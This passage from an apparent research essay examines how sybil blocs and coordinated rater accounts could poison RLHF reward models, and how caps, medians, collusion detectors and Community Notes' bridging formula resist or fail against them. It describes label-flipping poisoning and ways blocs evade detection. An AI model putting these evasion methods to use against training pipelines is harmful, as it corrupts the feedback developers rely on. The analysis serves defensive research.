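These settings give almost no formal protection against manipulation. With $\varepsilon = 3$, one rater can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely, for example by raising the chance that the reward model prefers a wrong answer from 1% to 20%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is about 3,000. For a bloc of $k$ accounts, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so ten accounts at $\varepsilon = 3$ could in theory make almost any outcome nearly certain. The real effect of ten accounts among 1,800 is surely much smaller, but that doesn't follow from the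 privacy theorem. The theorem also assumes that the prompts and responses are fixed, which isn't true when chatbot users write their own prompts.

The filter in AUP-RLHF might remove some hostile raters, such as accounts that reverse every answer. An account that gives a false answer on one comparison in 50 would have nearly the same average as the others, so it would pass the filter. The filter could also drop an honest rater with unusual taste.

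In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) apply differential privacy only while training the reward model, and derive the language model's behaviour from that private reward model. Their method worked better than earlier private methods on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Like Zhang and colleagues, they measured how much quality is lost at a given level of privacy, not how well the model withstands an attack.

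| Method | Test on a reward model | Test against hostile participants |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised median and Mehestan | None known | Simulated voters who submit random scores |
| Ratings from a network of payments | None known | Simulated attacks on a marketplace |
| Weights for near-duplicate responses | One prompt, with simulated raters | None known; the test added copies to the data |
| Limit on contributions per account | In use for InstructGPT's prompts, but no known test of its effect | None known |
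| Clipped gradients for each rater | Two datasets, for privacy | None known |
| Rater-level differential privacy | Two datasets, for privacy | None known |

The missing test would not be hard to run. Researchers could take an existing poisoning attack, assign the flipped labels to a few accounts among many honest ones, and measure how many accounts the attack needs with and without a cap. They would also have to measure how much less the reward model learns from honest raters on rare subjects under the cap, since there may be too few of those raters to overcome it.

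## Telling a bloc from a real minority

A cap or a median limits the influence of small honest groups as well as small blocs, because their votes can look exactly the same. Suppose 100 anonymous raters compare two responses, and 70 choose A while 30 choose B. One person may be running all 30 accounts, or they may belong to 30 members of a community who share a view. A rule that uses only the votes must give the same result in both cases, so it can't discard the fake votes without also discarding the community's votes.

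Longer voting records help only if blocs and communities leave different ones. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the records when the group is sincere, and $Q$ the distribution when it is a bloc. For any detector,

$$\Pr_Q(\text{flag}) - \Pr_P(\text{flag}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. If a bloc copies a community's habits perfectly, the distance is zero, and a detector that catches 90% of such blocs also accuses 90% of such communities. A better algorithm can't change this. The developer needs information that a bloc finds hard to copy, or a reason to treat the two groups alike.

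### A mild preference against a serious harm

Suppose a chatbot could add calorie counts to every recipe. On a scale from −5 to 5, 70 of 100 raters rate this change 1 because they find it slightly useful. The other 30 rate it −5. They may be people with a history of eating disorders whom the counts would seriously harm, or they may be sybils. The mean score is −0.8 and the median is 1.

| Who the 30 are | Average effect on real people | Choice by mean | Choice by median |
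|---|---|---|---|
| People whom the counts harm | −0.8 | No counts | Counts |
| Sybils | 1 | No counts | Counts |

If the standard is the average effect, the mean gives the right result when the 30 are real, and the median does when they are sybils. The mean rejects the counts whenever the harm to each of the 30 is more than 7/3 of the benefit to each of the others. The median accepts the counts however serious that harm is. It protects the result from exaggeration by ignoring strong feelings, including any that are genuine.

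The mean protects the minority only while the majority reports honestly. If 21 of the 70 raise their scores from 1 to 5, the mean becomes positive. If everyone exaggerates as far as the scale allows, the mean rises to 2, and the majority wins as it would in a plain vote.

Ordinary reward modelling protects the minority even less, because a 70–30 vote produces the same reward gap whether the 30 are mildly annoyed or in danger. If the same people lose on every subject, the trained model may never reflect their views. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the failure to consider a minority's preferences when ethics requires it, and suggests that treating dissent as noise is one cause.

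### When dissent is an error

Whether dissenting ratings are noise depends on why the developer asked for ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, dissent from it is an error, and it hardly matters whether the 30 are sybils or a community, since the designers may overrule either. A median suits this purpose because there is one target and the disagreement around it is noise. But designers can defend the data better by labelling some comparisons themselves and dropping raters who often disagree with them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened applicants partly by their agreement with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. This test works even if most applicants belong to a bloc, provided that they don't know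 which answers the designers will check.

Raters who supply evidence may be reporting on a plain fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. Majority rule is well justified here if raters judge independently. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so a dissenter is probably wrong. This calculation fails if many raters share a mistaken belief or a plan. Majority rule also gives a pharmacist's vote no more weight than anyone else's. Since the question has a correct answer, the developer can look it up after a single credible objection instead of counting objections.

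The evidence can also be about what people value, such as whether they find an expression offensive. If 30% of the public do, that 30% is part of the answer. Coyne considers a binary label inappropriate in this case and recommends keeping the proportion. The median of the votes discards the proportion, so it is the wrong tool here even if every rater is honest.

If raters have authority, their votes count because of whom they represent, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, which needs to be a random or representative sample of the population. Legislatures commonly settle disputes by majority rule, and people have more reason to accept a defeat if they can expect to win on other issues. A median can be legitimate on this view, although a permanent minority may deserve extra weight. Sybils have no standing, however sensible their opinions.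 This view therefore depends most on telling a real minority from a group of Sybils, which can't be done from anonymous votes.

Developers often don't specify which role they intend. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. A 70–30 split might therefore come from raters who agree about the response but are answering different questions.

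### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some dissenting ratings don't reflect a settled view. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer prompts, 16.7% of the ratings on pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

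PluriHarms found that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels. It measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. It split the raters at the median inconsistency, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

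The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. They add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure comes from that sum, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels.

The filter also tended to remove raters who saw less harm in the prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the inconsistent ratings as less valid. But someone who carefully separates harmless questions about privacy from dangerous ones will also give varied scores within that theme, so the filter may discard some careful, permissive raters along with the careless ones. Whether the filter would improve a reward model is still unknown.

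Asking raters to confirm their votes is a weak check, because honest raters may not notice when a label is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They didn't object in 91% of those cases, and many defended the response they had rejected.

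Wu also trained reward models on partly reversed labels. Reversing 30% of labels nearly destroyed the reward signal when the reversed labels were on the closest comparisons, but left it largely intact when they were on the clearest ones. Honest opinions are also likely to be least firm on close comparisons, so false labels do the most damage where it is hardest to tell a bloc from a community or from indifference.

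A developer can measure firmness by asking some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated questions should expose careless raters, but a script that runs 30 accounts can answer each one the same way both times.

### Accounts that vote alike

Accounts that share an owner should agree more often than unrelated accounts do. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses this to find hostile raters from their votes alone. Like Dawid and Skene, it assumes that honest raters make errors independently, and it needs more than four honest raters when there are two labels. A community with a shared view breaks that assumption, so the method could class its members as hostile. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes a gentler approach that models the dependence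 between raters instead of removing them. The developer could then count 30 very similar votes as only a few independent pieces of evidence. That is reasonable when the votes are evidence about a fact, but if raters have the authority to decide the answer, each of 30 real people is entitled to a full vote.

Other tests compare each account with past voters. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare AI answers about scientific literature, uses a test from Chatbot Arena. For each vote, the test calculates the share $p_i$ of past ratings on the same match-up that were at least as high. It then adds up

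$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ln p_i$$

over the account's first $j$ votes, and flags the account if the total is improbably large.

Suppose the higher rating is always the minority's choice, and a sincere dissenter gives it every time. If 30% of past voters agreed with the dissenter, each vote adds 2.4 to the total. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the total crosses the limit after about 150 votes. If only 10% agreed, it crosses after six. The test therefore flags members of the smallest minorities soonest, and it is no more likely to catch a sybil who casts the same votes.

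A bloc can avoid tests for unusual voting by voting normally on everything it doesn't care about. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* assumes that honest users have similar preferences and tests for departures from them at a 1% significance level. The test caught manipulators who voted at random on models other than their target, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking exposed some of those who followed it, but also misinformed everyone else.

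Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards any vote against a model whose expected win rate is above a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and honest voters split 90–10, the filter deletes every minority vote and the preference looks unanimous. Min and colleagues conclude that thorough protection against vote rigging is difficult.

The best measurements of collusion detection come from academic peer review. Reviewers at computer science conferences state which papers they would like to review, and some form rings to get each other's papers. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether these requests could reveal the rings. They planted artificial rings in two datasets, one with about 600 reviewers and one with about 2,500, and ran several fraud-detection algorithms on both.

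When ten colluders asked to review all of each other's papers, no algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the real ring by more than 31% on average. A ten-name list with that much overlap would contain about five colluders and five innocent people. Larger rings were easier to find. Undetected rings got up to 30% of their members' papers assigned to another member.

Jecmen and colleagues also counted how often honest reviewers formed similar groups, since people who work on the same topic want to read each other's papers. A ring can't be identified with confidence from its requests if honest groups of the same size are equally close-knit. But the algorithms also missed some rings that were closer-knit than any honest group of their size, so this limit explains only part of the failure.

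More recent results are mixed. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) made 5% of reviewers collude and set each detector to flag 5% of honest reviewers. The best detector scored 0.322 on $F_1$, which combines the share of colluders caught with the share of flagged reviewers who are guilty. A detector that caught every colluder would score 0.68 at that false-positive rate. The best score corresponds to catching about 37% of colluders, with about 70% of flagged reviewers being innocent. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) kept false positives below 1% in tests on data from ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

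Even a 1% false positive rate is high when sybils are rare. Among 10,000 accounts with 50 sybils, a detector with that rate would flag about 100 honest accounts. If it also caught every sybil, two thirds of the flagged accounts would still be honest. That may be acceptable if the developer only reviews those accounts, but not if it deletes their votes. The false positive rate can also be much higher than average for communities whose members really do vote alike.

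Timing and account history raise the same difficulty. Thirty accounts that opened in one week and voted within an hour look suspicious, but members of a patients' group might do the same after reading a newsletter. Older accounts look less suspicious, but people can buy them. Working conditions can also produce similar votes without any plan or shared values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that such conditions systematically change what raters reward, as a hypothesis to test.

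The patients' group also shows that a bloc and a real minority can be the same people. If its members agree to vote against calorie counts, they are coordinating, but they are also reporting a real harm. A developer who treats raters as independent witnesses should discount their votes, while one who treats raters as representatives could regard the newsletter as ordinary campaigning.

### Agreement between groups that usually disagree

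Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, doesn't rely on the number of supporters. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$:

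$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is the user's leniency, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that usually corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after the formula accounts for shared viewpoints, and it has to pass a threshold.

If the users' positions are fixed, the formula fits a straight line to the ratings across the scale of viewpoints. The line's height at the middle determines $i_n$. Suppose that 70 users are at 0.5 on the scale and 30 are at −0.5, that they are equally lenient, and that a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. If all of the larger camp and none of the smaller one find a note helpful, the average is 0.7 but the line's height at the middle is 0.5. Another 1,000 supporters in the larger camp would raise the average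 to 0.97 and leave the middle at 0.5. If 70% of each camp find the note helpful, the height at the middle is 0.7. (These figures ignore a penalty that pulls all the estimates towards zero.)

A reward model trained on such scores would treat a dispute between the two camps as a tie, even if one were far larger. That would protect the people harmed by calorie counts if they formed one of the camps. But they probably have varied political views, in which case 70% of each camp would favour the counts and the minority would lose as before. X uses a single scale because extra ones might pick up differences in writing style or humour. A bloc of 30 sybils could also gain this protection by building up a record of opposing everyone else, because the formula would then treat them as a camp whose consent was needed.

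Coordinated accounts can also pretend to belong to different camps. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, simulated this with real data and found that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. This result applies only to the formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

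Blocking a good note may be the greater danger. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on about 1.8 million simulated ratings. A bloc of around 20% of raters could suppress every helpful note from the side it opposed. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a bloc as small as 5% could suppress 90% of those notes.

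X's code also removes raters whose judgments match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter removed most bad raters while they were rare, but it failed once they reached about 12% and began to determine the outcomes. Even without any bad raters, the algorithm's requirement of broad agreement generally left about 40% of helpful notes unpublished, and more than 80% when honest raters differed greatly in leniency.

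A median has a known breakdown point, but *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally described what this kind of ranking guarantees. Although an extra low score can never raise a median, Selvam and colleagues found that an extra "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, because it tilts the fitted line.

### Asking people the bloc didn't choose

X's newest safeguard compares the raters who chose to vote on a note with raters X invited to vote. X doesn't publish the note if the invited raters' score differs too much from the score from all raters. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asked 1% of users about each note, a bloc would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same effect.

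A developer could investigate the calorie counts in the same way, by drawing 200 people at random from a pool with good identity checks and asking them the same question. If 30% of the pool object, between 24% and 36% of the sample should object in 19 cases out of 20. If the original objectors were sybils who aren't in the pool, far fewer people should object. The developer can also ask those who object how serious the problem is for them, which a plain vote wouldn't reveal.

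Random samples often miss very small communities. If one person in 1,000 has a condition that makes a response dangerous, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including nobody with it. The developer would have to recruit such people deliberately, perhaps through a patients' organisation, and trust that organisation to confirm who has the condition. The developer can also ask objectors for their reasons. Sybils can invent reasons too, but if the objection is that a recipe contains an undeclared allergen, the developer can check the ingredients, however many accounts complained.
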